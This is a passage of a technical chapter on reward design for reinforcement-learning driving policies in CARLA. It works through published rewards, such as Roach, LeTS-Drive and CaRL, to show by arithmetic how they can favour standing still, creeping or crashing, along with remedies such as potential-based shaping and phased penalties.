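In *DriveMind*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, testing their own reward against fourteen others in CARLA. They gave every policy the same network and training settings, and trained each for one million steps. Several of the rewards use a vision-language model, a neural network that measures how well an image matches a sentence such as "no collisions occur". A view of a parked car can match that sentence very well. The table shows some of the results. Collision speed is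 the average speed at impact, and the success rate is the share of episodes in which the car reached its goal without a collision.

| Reward | What it is based on | Average speed | Collision speed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC | collision penalty only | 0.37 km/h | 0.24 km/h | 0% |
| TIRL-PPO | collision penalty only | 0.43 km/h | 0.10 km/h | 0% |
| VLM-RM | match with a fixed description | 0.20 km/h | 0.003 km/h | 0% |
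| LORD | penalty for undesired states | 0.17 km/h | 0.02 km/h | 0% |
| LORD-Speed | a variant of LORD | 18.9 km/h | 2.80 km/h | 67% |
| ASAP-RL-PPO | progress, overtaking and safety | 1.25 km/h | 0.61 km/h | 0% |
| DriveMind | image matching, speed and lane keeping, among others | 19.4 km/h | 0.01 km/h | 97% |

The two policies with only a collision penalty barely moved, as expected from the arithmetic. VLM-RM achieved the lowest collision speed of all the methods by barely moving, so a designer who looked only at safety scores would have picked it.

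These speeds could mean that the policies learned to stand still, or that they learned nothing. In this setup, a single number between −1 and 1 controls both pedals. Positive values press the accelerator and negative values press the brake. A policy that has learned nothing and outputs random values around zero will brake about half the time and hardly get anywhere. A collision penalty gives a slow car almost no feedback, so training may have changed the policies little. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the policies before and after training, or placing them in moving traffic at speed to see whether they brake.

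A progress term in the reward does not guarantee movement. ASAP-RL-PPO's reward encourages progress and overtaking, yet the car averaged 1.25 km/h. Wasif and colleagues describe this policy as aggressive, which is hard to reconcile with such a low speed. Its failure may be due more to the shared training settings than to its reward, since settings that suit one reward can make another fail.

Wasif and colleagues also removed parts of their own reward. Removing the part that multiplies scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability cut the average speed from 19.4 to 0.58 km/h, even though the reward still included a separate task term (their example is progress along the route). Removing the vision-language part only reduced the speed to 17.6 km/h. So the scores for the car's motion got it moving, while the vision-language part mainly made its driving safer and more reliable.

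### A safety reward for holding the brake

A reward can also favour standing still if it gives credit for safety at every step. In *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022) built a controller that monitors a separate driving system and can override it, for instance by braking hard. To measure danger, they divide the road ahead into cells and count how many the car could reach safely within three seconds. The threat indicator is the share of reachable cells that other road users block. It is 0 on a clear road and 1 if no safe path is left.

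The controller's reward included a safety term equal to 1 minus a danger indicator, so a car in no danger received the full amount. During training, the controller learned to hold the emergency brake, because a stationary car in no danger received the safety reward at every step. Other reward functions have the same flaw in their comfort terms, which give a bonus for smoothness at rest, or in their speed terms, which reward a car for waiting at a traffic light.

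The reward had a separate term for travelling along the planned path, so on a clear road, driving would have earned more than braking because the car would have received both rewards. But Jha and colleagues found that the safety term dominated. If most of the reward is available at a standstill, driving adds relatively little, and a network that estimates returns imperfectly can easily miss the difference. They had also planned a penalty for every intervention, which would have made constant braking much less rewarding, but they set it to zero because the sudden change in reward disturbed the training.

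Jha and colleagues addressed this by multiplying the safety term by the distance the car covers in each step, relative to the distance it would cover on an empty road. A stationary car therefore receives no reward for being safe. They write that this reduced the problem, but don't claim to have eliminated it.

Under the revised reward, braking lowers the immediate reward even when it may be needed. Suppose the threat indicator is 0.6 and the car is travelling at full speed. Before weighting, the safety term is 0.4 if the car drives on and 0 if it stops. Braking therefore increases the total reward only if it avoids a larger loss later. In the simulated scenes it evidently did, since a crash ended the episode and with it all future rewards. With the controller, accidents fell from 565 to 128 in 1,000 scenes in which another car cut in ahead.

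Nothing in the trained controller's reward encouraged gentle braking. Jha and colleagues defined a comfort term but left it out to shorten training, partly because the driving systems they supervised did not account for comfort either. The term is also flawed because it subtracts signed jerk rather than its absolute value, so a car would earn points for slamming on the brakes and lose them for releasing the pedal. Over a whole stop the two would nearly cancel out, so a violent stop would score about the same on this term as a gentle one.

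### Getting the car to move

If standing still earns the highest return, the reward must change, but if the policy is stuck in a local optimum, changing the training method may be enough.

Jaeger and colleagues advise keeping the crash penalty small enough not to discourage the policy from starting to drive. In their CARLA reward, a complete route is worth 100 points and a collision costs 1 point. On a 1.5-kilometre route, 1 point corresponds to 15 metres. If other penalties and discounting are ignored, an untrained policy that averages more than 15 metres before crashing scores higher than a parked car. With a collision penalty of 50 points, it would have to average more than 750 metres, which an untrained policy cannot do. The small penalty still deters a skilled policy from crashing, because a crash also forfeits the points for the rest of the route.

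Designers can similarly phase in the comfort penalty. Training begins with the penalty's weight near zero, and the car learns to drive, however roughly. The weight then rises in stages. By the time the penalty is large, the policy already earns a steady reward for speed, which it would lose by standing still.

The same reasoning applies to a walking robot whose reward includes penalties for motor effort and jerky joint motion. Its first attempts at walking take a lot of effort and cover little ground, so it earns more by standing still. If the penalties start small, the robot can learn to walk before it has to walk efficiently.

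A phased-in penalty works only if the exploration noise shrinks as the penalty's weight grows. By the formula given earlier, a car cruising at 15 m/s earns 1 − 50wσ² points per step, which is positive only when w is below 1/(50σ²).

| Noise in the acceleration | Highest weight at which noisy cruising beats standing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.08 |
| 0.1 m/s² | 2 |
| 0.05 m/s² | 8 |

If the weight reaches 1 while the noise is still 0.5 m/s², even a policy that has learned to drive may stop driving. Reducing the noise too early is also risky, because the policy may keep the rough habits it learned without a penalty. Phasing in the penalty cannot fix a bad final reward. If the jerk penalty is not squared and its final weight is above break-even, stopping the car earns more than driving once the full penalty applies.

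Another approach takes smoothness out of the reward and instead adds a penalty to the training loss when the policy's average actions differ between successive observations. A similar penalty, which compares the average actions for an observation and a slightly altered copy of it, discourages the policy from reacting to tiny sensor errors. This technique, called smoothness regularisation, applies to the policy's intended actions and not to random deviations from them. Exploration noise is therefore not penalised, and the policy no longer has an incentive to brake to avoid that penalty.

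Smoothness regularisation has its own drawbacks. A policy that always outputs the same braking command is perfectly smooth by this measure, so the reward still needs a strong progress term. The technique also takes no account of an action's consequences, so it discourages a sudden stop for a child on the road as much as a sudden stop for no reason. In a reward, the penalty for the jolt can be offset by the benefit of avoiding the collision. Finally, the technique limits changes in the commands rather than the jerk that passengers feel, which also depends on the engine, brakes and suspension.

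The most direct remedy is a penalty for idling. Under a collision penalty alone, standing still scores the same as perfect driving, so even a small deduction per step breaks the tie. With a heavy jerk penalty, the deduction would have to be huge. At a weight of 1 and noise of 0.5 m/s², cruising loses a net 11.5 points per step, so the idling penalty would have to be larger than that. A car waiting 30 seconds at a red light would then lose about 3,450 points without discounting, while a car travelling at exactly 15 m/s for a whole 50-second episode earns 500 for its speed. The policy will learn to run the light or hit the car in front unless the penalty for doing so is even larger. A designer can exempt necessary stops, but then the simulator needs rules to decide which stops are necessary, and the car can still avoid the penalty by creeping just above the speed that counts as idling.

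Ending the episode when the car gets stuck is gentler but may have no effect. Wasif and colleagues ended an episode when the car stayed below 1 km/h for 90 seconds, but several of their policies still stalled. If a car receives no reward while standing still, ending the episode then doesn't reduce its total reward. If the reward consists only of penalties, ending early may even be an advantage, because it prevents further penalties.

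Jaeger and colleagues rely on discounting to discourage waiting, because under their reward, waiting only lowers the value of the rest of the route. But discounting has this effect only if the car can still earn rewards. If only penalties lie ahead, delaying them makes them count for less, so the same discount factor encourages the car to wait.

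## An audit of nineteen published driving rewards

A designer can find many faults in a reward before training by calculating what different drives would earn. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for other researchers' published rewards. They gathered every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from respected driving venues, for a total of 19. They studied ten of these closely, chosen arbitrarily by their own account. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the events that end an episode, so they got the other nine papers' missing details from their authors. They published a revised version of their paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

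The audit consists of eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same. | 13 of 19 papers use shaping, and none of the eight studied closely gives a guarantee |
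| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from people. | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking at a crash rate people would not accept. | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | A trained policy drives badly in a way that the reward encourages. | 1 paper |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something people care about, such as comfort. | no count |
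| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome. | no count |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked right. | all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details that affect which behaviour earns most. | 9 of 10 papers |

### A crash against a parked car

To test a reward function's preference order, Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. People would rather the car stay parked than be certain to crash, so staying parked should have the higher return.

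In one of the ten papers, Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka train a car to drive through a roundabout in CARLA. At each 0.1-second step, the car earns points equal to its speed in metres per second, up to 5 points at 5 m/s, and fewer above that speed. It loses a fixed 0.1 points and half the square of its steering angle. The steering penalty is the only term related to comfort. The car also loses 10 points for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane. Knox and colleagues assume a 125-metre route, a steady 5 m/s, no steering penalty and a time limit of 50 seconds.

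| Drive | Speed | Time | Collision and lane | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 1,250 | −25 | 0 | 1,225 |
| Crashes halfway | 625 | −12.5 | −11 | 601.5 |
| Stays parked | 0 | −50 | 0 | −50 |

The drive that ends in a crash earns about 650 points more than parking. Even a car that crashed immediately would lose only about 11 points, while the parked car loses 50. The collision penalty would have to exceed 661 points to rank the two drives correctly. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, but applying the paper's own discount factor gives the same order, with returns of roughly 520 for the crash and −29 for parking.

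Seven of the nine rewards that allow this comparison fail it. (In the tenth paper, collisions appear to be impossible.) The reward published with the CARLA simulator is the most extreme. It adds 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision with total damage.

A progress term alone can fail a similar comparison. If it rewards the share of the route covered, a car that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half of its trips and declines the rest. Knox and colleagues would rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

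The ranking of two bad drives does not determine what the best policy does. In the roundabout, arriving safely earns twice as much as crashing, so a perfectly trained car would neither crash nor park. The ranking matters when a car cannot rule out a crash, and so does the difference in reward between crashing and parking.

### The crash rate at which driving stops paying

Suppose a policy arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. At some value of p, its expected return equals the return of a parked car:

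G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Knox and colleagues call the arrival rate at which a policy earns the same reward by driving as by staying parked the "indifference point". A policy earns more by driving only if it arrives more often than that.

The audit's example with a smoothness term is LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system by Cai and others for driving through crowds. Its reward subtracts 0.1 points for every 0.1-second step and another 0.1 for every action that includes acceleration or braking. It subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at speed v. On a 40-metre route with a 120-second time limit, the trained car took 29.6 seconds on average and changed speed 18.2 times.

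| Drive | Time | Smoothness | Collision | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | −29.6 | −1.8 | 0 | −31.4 |
| Stays parked | −120 | 0 | 0 | −120 |
| Crashes halfway at 1.35 m/s | −14.8 | −0.9 | −2,326 | −2,342 |

The audit lists −515.71 for the crash, the value for a collision at zero speed, but its later figures match −2,342. Arriving scores 88.6 points more than parking, and crashing scores 2,222 points less, so it takes about 25 successful trips to offset one crash, which gives p = 0.9617. Those 25 trips and the half trip that ends in the crash total 1.02 kilometres per collision.

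LeTS-Drive has the strictest of the nine rewards. The only other one that ranks parking above a crash, from a paper by Isele and others on crossing intersections, has an indifference point of 0.11 kilometres per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the estimated rate of police-reported collisions for American 16- and 17-year-olds, the worst age group, and multiplied it by 37 to represent drunk drivers of that age. The result is roughly one collision per 2,000 kilometres. A car at LeTS-Drive's indifference point would crash 2,000 times as often.

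This comparison is rough. A simulator counts every contact, whereas drivers often don't report scrapes to the police, and driving 40 metres through a crowd is harder than driving 40 metres on an ordinary road. But these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

The smoothness term barely affects the result. Without it, the indifference point would be 1.00 kilometres per collision. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 1 point per action would move the indifference point to 1.26 kilometres, because each successful trip would earn less and more trips would be needed to offset a crash. At about 5 points, a trip with 18.2 speed changes would earn no more than parking, even if the car never crashed.

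The term is also a poor measure of smoothness, because it penalizes light and heavy braking equally. The gentle stop from 10 m/s described earlier takes 6 seconds and would lose 6 points, while the abrupt one takes 5 seconds and would lose only 5.

LeTS-Drive's reward would need a crash penalty of about 4.4 million points to set a standard of at most one collision per 2,000 kilometres. A penalty that large could make an untrained policy stall, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well or phasing in the penalty.

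The CARLA reward of Jaeger and colleagues fails the audit's comparison by design. Its collision penalty is deliberately small, so a car that crashes halfway earns about 49 points, while a parked car earns none. The finished reward would therefore favour setting out even when a crash was certain, so a policy cannot learn from it when conditions are too dangerous to drive.

Weights are hard to choose partly because the terms have different units. Knox and colleagues propose expressing them all in money. The US Department of Transportation has already put a price on deaths, valuing a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A comfort term would need an estimate of what passengers would pay for a smoother ride.

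### Looking for loopholes

The loophole check starts from a drive in which a trained policy does something wrong. The designer computes the return of that drive, changes the drive just enough to remove the fault, and computes the return again. If the faulty drive has the higher return, the reward encourages the fault.

Knox and colleagues found one example in a 2018 paper by Jaritz and others on a racing game. The reward is v × (cos α − d), where v is the car's speed, α is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the middle of the road. The trained car stayed in the middle of the track, although racing drivers cut across bends to go faster. For example, a car might take a bend at 20 m/s in the middle, or at 22 m/s by driving an average of 0.3 metres off-centre. If d is in metres and the angle is small, the slower line gets about 20 points per step and the faster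 one about 22 × 0.7 = 15.4. Jaritz and others also tried a version that subtracts d only beyond half the road's width, which would give the faster line about 22 points.

Their simplest reward, the speed v alone, has a less obvious fault. Speed summed over time is distance, so without discounting, the car earns the same total reward for a full lap at any speed.

Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published work, perhaps because designers had already tuned them away. But one formula in their appendix, from a 2020 paper by Wang and others, has a large loophole as written. The policy in that paper makes one high-level decision per second on average. Its reward penalises any gap between the car's speed and a reference speed, and gives up to 7.5 points per second for keeping away from other vehicles. The loophole arises because the policy sets the reference speed itself, by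 choosing to speed up or slow down.

The following calculation is not in the audit. On an empty 1-kilometre route, a car at 60 km/h arrives after 60 seconds with 550 points, including 100 for reaching the goal. If it lowers its reference speed to just over 10 km/h, it arrives shortly before the 360-second time limit and collects the distance bonus throughout, totalling about 2,790 points. Discounting at the paper's rate of 0.99 narrows the gap, but the slower drive still scores 729 points against 394 for the faster one.

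The audit contains no report of the trained policy creeping. The software may have limited how low the reference speed could go, nearby traffic would have reduced the bonus, or training may never have produced this behavior. Calculating the reward can reveal an incentive to creep, but a test drive is needed to check whether the policy acts on it.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

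Knox and colleagues found that most of the 19 papers use reward shaping to encourage habits that usually go with good driving, such as steering straight or staying in the same lane. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

Shaping is safe if it cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping with this property. The designer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state, meaning a complete description of the situation at one moment. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

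F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted sum of these extra rewards, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the total is −Φ of the starting state, whatever the car did in between. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, note that this holds however the environment responds to the policy's actions.

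Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example of a term that fails the condition. A bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching its goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal but subtracts nothing for a step back. One step forward and one back now earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If each step back also lost 3 points, as a potential would require, the round trip would lose 2 points. The slides cite a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle, trained with this kind of faulty reward, rode in circles around its starting point.

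In a car, a reward for every increase in speed would fail in the same way. The car could collect points by repeatedly accelerating and braking, which passengers would feel. The original CARLA reward avoids this by adding 0.05 points for each km/h gained and subtracting the same amount for each km/h lost. But it does not reset the potential to zero at the end of an episode. In Knox and colleagues' calculation, a car that crashes at 60 km/h keeps 3 points for its speed, which it would have lost by braking to a stop.

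Even safe shaping can make learning harder. Suppose the potential is minus the remaining distance in metres, and γ is 0.99. A car standing 1,000 metres from its goal then receives −990 + 1,000 = 10 points per step for staying still. If the potential is instead the distance already covered, the same car receives nothing at the start of its route and a small penalty for stopping later. Both versions leave the best policy unchanged, but they give an untrained policy very different signals. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective without changing the preferences it encodes. They found that the benefit of shaping also depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the rest of the reward.

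Potentials suit progress because they can guide a car towards a goal that it would otherwise rarely reach. They cannot make the final policy more comfortable, because a comfort term written as a potential adds up to the same total for every drive, smooth or rough. Comfort has to be part of the actual reward, where its weight can affect the final policy.

### From the formula to the trained car

If its assumptions about speed, route and episode length are right, the audit shows which of several drives earns the most reward. It cannot predict which of them a policy will learn. In the previous section, exploration noise could make a policy stall even though the reward favoured moving, and here a reward that favours creeping apparently did no visible harm. A bad incentive found by calculation is still worth fixing, because longer training or a better algorithm may lead a policy to exploit it.

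Small details outside the formula, such as when an episode ends, can also reverse the answer. The reward in a 2020 paper by Toromanoff and others gives up to 1 point per step for driving at a desired speed. If that speed is 30 km/h, a car creeping at 1 km/h receives 0.275 points per step. During training, the route had no end, so normal driving always earned more. But if the episode ended after 1 kilometre, with no time limit or discounting, the creeping car would take an hour and collect 9,900 points, while a car driving normally would collect 1,200.

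Published results often make it hard to trace bad driving to its cause. Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, only three reported the return of their trained policies. The others gave measures such as success rates, which do not show whether a car crashed because the reward favoured crashing or because training failed to optimise the reward well enough.

Trial and error also hides problems because designers who adjust a reward until the car drives well have tested it with only one algorithm, in one set of scenes and for a limited training time. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the versions they tested. A reward that passed those tests can still produce unexpected behavior, such as waiting at green lights, as a policy in the next section did.

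In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues object that the eight checks are hard to carry out by hand, because nobody can list every behaviour that a reward might encourage in a complex environment. They call for automatic validation and suggest starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations. The objection applies mainly to loopholes, since comparing a crash with a parked car takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

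The review also shows that adding a comfort term can create a new fault. Two papers penalise hard braking, and this penalty can conflict with safety. For example, if the penalty is 1 point for a hard stop and 10 for a collision, and nothing else affects the reward, braking hard increases the expected return only when the chance of a collision would otherwise exceed 10 percent. A larger collision penalty lowers this threshold, so the two weights have to be chosen together.

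### A reward that includes risk

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, designed a reward that penalises danger before a collision happens. It estimates risk from the distance to other vehicles and obstacles, and from how much room the car would need if both it and the other vehicle behaved badly. For example, the car should have enough room to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, even if the car reacts after a short delay. For crossing traffic, the reward uses the time until a collision.

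Abouelazm and colleagues rank the objectives in their reward by weight, with progress and risk at 1, lane keeping and speed at 0.25, and comfort at 0.0625. Similar rankings often put progress last, but the researchers moved it up because a low weight could teach the car to stay still.

Comfort has very little effect on the reward. The comfort term averages acceleration, steering rate and jerk, each as a share of its maximum. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the maximum jerk would be 80 m/s³, so a jerk at nuPlan's limit of 4.13 m/s³ would subtract about 0.001 points, while progress at full speed adds 1 point per step.

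The paper opens with the blocked road described earlier, where a car may lose less by hitting an obstacle than by waiting. Its own reward does not entirely remove that incentive. A stationary car in the middle of its lane loses 0.125 points per step for being below the desired speed, even if it stops far enough back to avoid the risk penalty. The penalty for a collision is 25 points at very low speed and 50 at full speed. Without discounting, a car that waits more than 200 steps loses more points than it would in a slow collision. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever would lose only 12.5 points, so the car should wait.

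To test the reward, Abouelazm and colleagues trained three policies on CARLA intersections without traffic lights. One reward covered only traffic rules and progress, another added comfort and driving style (lane keeping and speed), and the full version also covered risk. The table shows the results at intersections not used in training, first at half the maximum traffic and then at the maximum.

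| Reward | Success | Collision | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and progress | 34.2% / 21.2% | 42.5% / 61.9% | 23.2% / 16.7% |
| With style and comfort | 64.0% / 36.3% | 35.5% / 62.7% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| With risk as well | 73.1% / 48.4% | 19.6% / 38.8% | 7.3% / 12.8% |

The risk term reduced the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points across three traffic levels, about two fifths of the rate without it. It also made the car leave the road more often, which Abouelazm and colleagues describe as a necessary trade-off for keeping a safe distance. Hardly any episodes ran out of time under any of the rewards, so stalling was not the problem. In full traffic, even the best policy crashed in more than a third of episodes.

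Adding the style and comfort terms at the same time nearly eliminated off-road driving, but the experiment did not test them separately, and lane keeping is a more likely cause than comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues did not report acceleration or jerk, so it is unknown whether such a small comfort weight made the ride smoother.

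## Waiting at green lights: the Roach reward and its replacement

*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) introduced Roach, a driving policy trained in CARLA. The name is short for "RL coach", because Roach was built to teach other policies that drive from camera images. Roach itself uses an exact overhead view of the road, the traffic and the lights. According to Jaeger and colleagues, it became the most popular reinforcement learning policy in CARLA, but when they retrained it, they found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights.

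### The reward, term by term

At each step of 0.1 seconds, Roach receives the sum of five terms.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1, minus the gap between actual and desired speed divided by 6 m/s |
| Position | −0.5 for each metre between the car and the centre line of its route |
| Heading | −1 for each radian between the car's direction and the lane's |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering command has changed by more than 0.01 since the last step |
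| End of episode | −1 minus the speed in m/s for a collision or for running a red light or stop sign; −1 for straying 3.5 metres from the route or standing for 90 seconds |

The desired speed is 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) on a clear road. If a vehicle, a pedestrian or a red light is ahead, it falls steadily with the remaining distance and reaches zero close to the obstacle.

Only the steering term concerns comfort, so nothing penalises harsh acceleration or braking. Zhang and colleagues added the steering term to stop the car from weaving, but its penalty does not scale with the size of the change. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, a turn of 0.2 loses 0.1 points if made in one step, a full point if spread over ten steps, and nothing if spread over more than twenty.

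### How waiting earns reward

When a car is stopped at a red light, its speed and the desired speed are both 0, so the speed term is 1, its maximum. A car travelling at 6 m/s on a clear road also gets 1. When the light turns green, the desired speed rises to 6 m/s. If the car stays stopped, its speed term drops to 0, so it misses out on reward but incurs no penalty. Once the light is red again, it earns 1 per step.

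Driving off also earns up to 1 point per step, but if the car hits something at 6 m/s, it loses 7 points and the episode ends, so it earns no later rewards. Jaeger and colleagues add that lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so the car loses little by waiting. Roach's training routes also never end, because the simulator picks a new destination whenever the car arrives, so the car can keep collecting points at the same light.

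Neither paper calculates how much reward a car gets by waiting, but an example can give an estimate. Suppose the light is red for 30 seconds and green for 10, and the car needs 3 seconds to reach 6 m/s. With Roach's discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward from the moment the light turns green is about 35 points for a car that never leaves the line and about 86 for one that sets off and never makes a mistake, so a good driver should go. But a policy that crashes 7.5 seconds after setting off, about 36 metres down the road, also gets only about 35 points, and one that crashes sooner gets less, so waiting is the better choice for a policy that cannot yet drive.

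The 90-second limit on standing does little to prevent this. After 900 steps of discounting, a loss of 100 points counts for about 0.01 points. Roach's inputs also don't include how long the car has been standing, so the policy cannot respond as the limit approaches.

The speed term comes from one of the papers in the audit, *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019). That paper used a stricter rule, which ended an episode with a reward of −1 if the car was stuck when it was neither behind an obstacle nor at a red light. A car waiting at a green light would have lost its future reward under that rule.

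### What the trained policies did

Jaeger and colleagues show an early version of Roach, trained for about 2 million steps, stopped at a green light. In many of their training runs, the policy later stopped waiting at green lights, but the final policies still approached them more slowly than they drove elsewhere. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s near the light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that slowing down made the car more likely to catch the next red light. They do not report in how many runs the policy waited, or how often.

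Their explanation is plausible because a moving car loses fractions of a point to small errors in position, heading and steering, which a well-placed stationary car avoids. If these errors add up to 0.1 points per step, waiting 30 seconds at a red light yields about 9.5 points more than driving for 30 seconds. Slowing from 4 to 3 m/s for three seconds loses about 4 points, so slowing increases the expected reward if it makes catching the red light much more likely.

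But the policy may have learned to slow down as a precaution. Running a red light ends the episode, and the penalty grows with speed, so it makes sense to slow down before a green light that could change. Researchers could test this by retraining the policy without the speed reward at red lights but with the same penalty for running them. If the car still slowed down at green lights, the penalty would be the cause.

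No problem showed up in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. Roach completed 95 percent of its routes without a collision or blockage in busy traffic in one of its training towns. However, they tested the best version from all training runs, which would tend to exclude any run that had learned to wait at green lights. A slow approach or a missed green light also doesn't lower the success rate, provided the car eventually arrives.

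### Standing still on an open road

Roach's reward can also keep a car parked where there is no traffic light. On a clear road, a stationary car in the middle of its lane gets no points for speed and no penalties, so its total is 0. If a policy early in training drives at 3 m/s, it gets 0.5 points for speed, but it might lose 0.4 for being 0.8 metres off-centre, 0.3 for pointing 0.3 radians (17 degrees) away from the lane's direction and 0.1 for constantly adjusting its steering. Its total would then be −0.3, which is worse than parking. With good steering, it would get almost 0.5 at the same speed. Driving therefore scores higher than parking only once the policy can steer, and it cannot learn to steer while the car is parked.

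This is a local optimum, since driving well earns far more than parking. Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 that standard PPO with Gaussian noise got stuck standing still. They fixed this by changing the training while keeping the reward. They replaced the Gaussian noise with a Beta distribution, which covers a fixed range and can favour extremes such as full braking. They also added an exploration loss, a training term that depends on how an episode ended. If the car was blocked, the term pushed the policy's actions from the last 10 seconds towards a distribution that averages 43 percent throttle. If the car had crashed or run a red light, it pushed them towards braking. With the exploration loss, PPO with Gaussian noise learned to drive, while some runs with the Beta distribution alone still collapsed.

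Jaeger and colleagues also call waiting at green lights a local minimum, their term for the same kind of trap. The rewards support this, since good driving earns 86 points and waiting earns 35. But here the reward also has a loophole, because the car earns the maximum reward for standing at the red light. Better exploration can get a parked car moving, but it doesn't remove that incentive, and policies that had learned to drive may still have exploited it.

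### Larger mini-batches

PPO averages each network update over a group of driving steps called a mini-batch. Large mini-batches make it practical to collect data from many simulators at once. Jaeger and colleagues tested two mini-batch sizes with the Roach reward and with their own simpler reward. They measured the driving score on longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark of 36 routes, each 1 to 2 kilometres long, with dangerous situations. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs.

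| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the Roach reward and the larger mini-batch, the car did not drive at all on many routes. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, which matches the trap described above. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that averaging over more steps removes random variation that would otherwise help the policy escape.

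Their method allows other explanations for the collapse. To enlarge the mini-batch, they collected four times as many driving steps before each round of updates, so the network received a quarter as many updates for the same amount of driving. Slow learning may therefore explain some of the collapse, although the simple reward improved under the same conditions. They also trained without Zhang and colleagues' exploration loss, which was meant to get blocked cars moving. The simple reward's best result, 38, is 4 points above Roach's best, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment shows that the Roach reward is fragile under these settings, but not that it always fails with large mini-batches.

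### Paying only for the route

Jaeger and colleagues' replacement, which they used to train a policy called CaRL, gives this reward at each step:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers during the step. Each p is a soft penalty factor between 0 and 1, and T is a terminal penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light. These and other serious infractions, such as leaving the road, end the episode.

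One soft factor is 0 while the car is on the pavement or in an oncoming lane. A second falls from 1 to 0 as the car drifts from the middle of its lane to the lane marking, and a third does the same as the car goes from 0 to 8 km/h over the speed limit. A fourth drops to 0.5 if a collision is forecast within the next second. The comfort factor loses one twelfth for each of the six comfort limits the car breaks, so it is never below 0.5.

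The next table compares Roach's speed term with the replacement on a 1.5-kilometre route, assuming no penalties.

| Situation | Roach speed term | CaRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| Driving at 6 m/s on a clear road | 1 | 0.04 |
| Standing at a red light | 1 | 0 |
| Standing at a green light | 0 | 0 |
| Pulling away on green, now at 3 m/s | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The whole route is worth 100 points however long the car takes, and the car earns them only by moving forward, so it gains no points by waiting for another red light.

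The formula doesn't reward speed directly. Jaeger and colleagues instead rely on discounting to discourage delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, missing a green light and waiting 40 seconds for the next one cuts the value of the remaining route to 1.8 percent of what it would have been. The car still has no reason to run a red light, because doing so ends the episode and forfeits the remaining reward, which is worth something even when heavily discounted.

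### The price of a jolt

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s on the same 1.5-kilometre route. In one step it covers 1 metre, or 0.0667 percent of the route, and earns 0.0667 points. If it has broken one comfort limit, it earns 0.0667 × 11/12 = 0.0611 points. If it has broken all six, it earns 0.0333.

In CARLA, the reduced factor applies for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. Breaking one limit therefore reduces the total reward by 2.8 points, or about 0.55 after discounting, which is about 8 percent of the 6.7 discounted points that steady driving earns. A harsh manoeuvre that breaks one limit still increases the return if it saves more than about 0.9 seconds, because being that much further ahead adds about 0.55 points.

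The abrupt stop from 10 m/s described earlier saves half a second. That would be too little to outweigh a comfort penalty, but the stop stays within the loose CARLA limits, so the car receives no penalty.

The long duration makes it even more important to keep the comfort factor above zero, because otherwise a policy early in training would receive almost no reward for moving. Factors for infractions that even an untrained policy can avoid, such as driving in an oncoming lane, can safely fall to zero.

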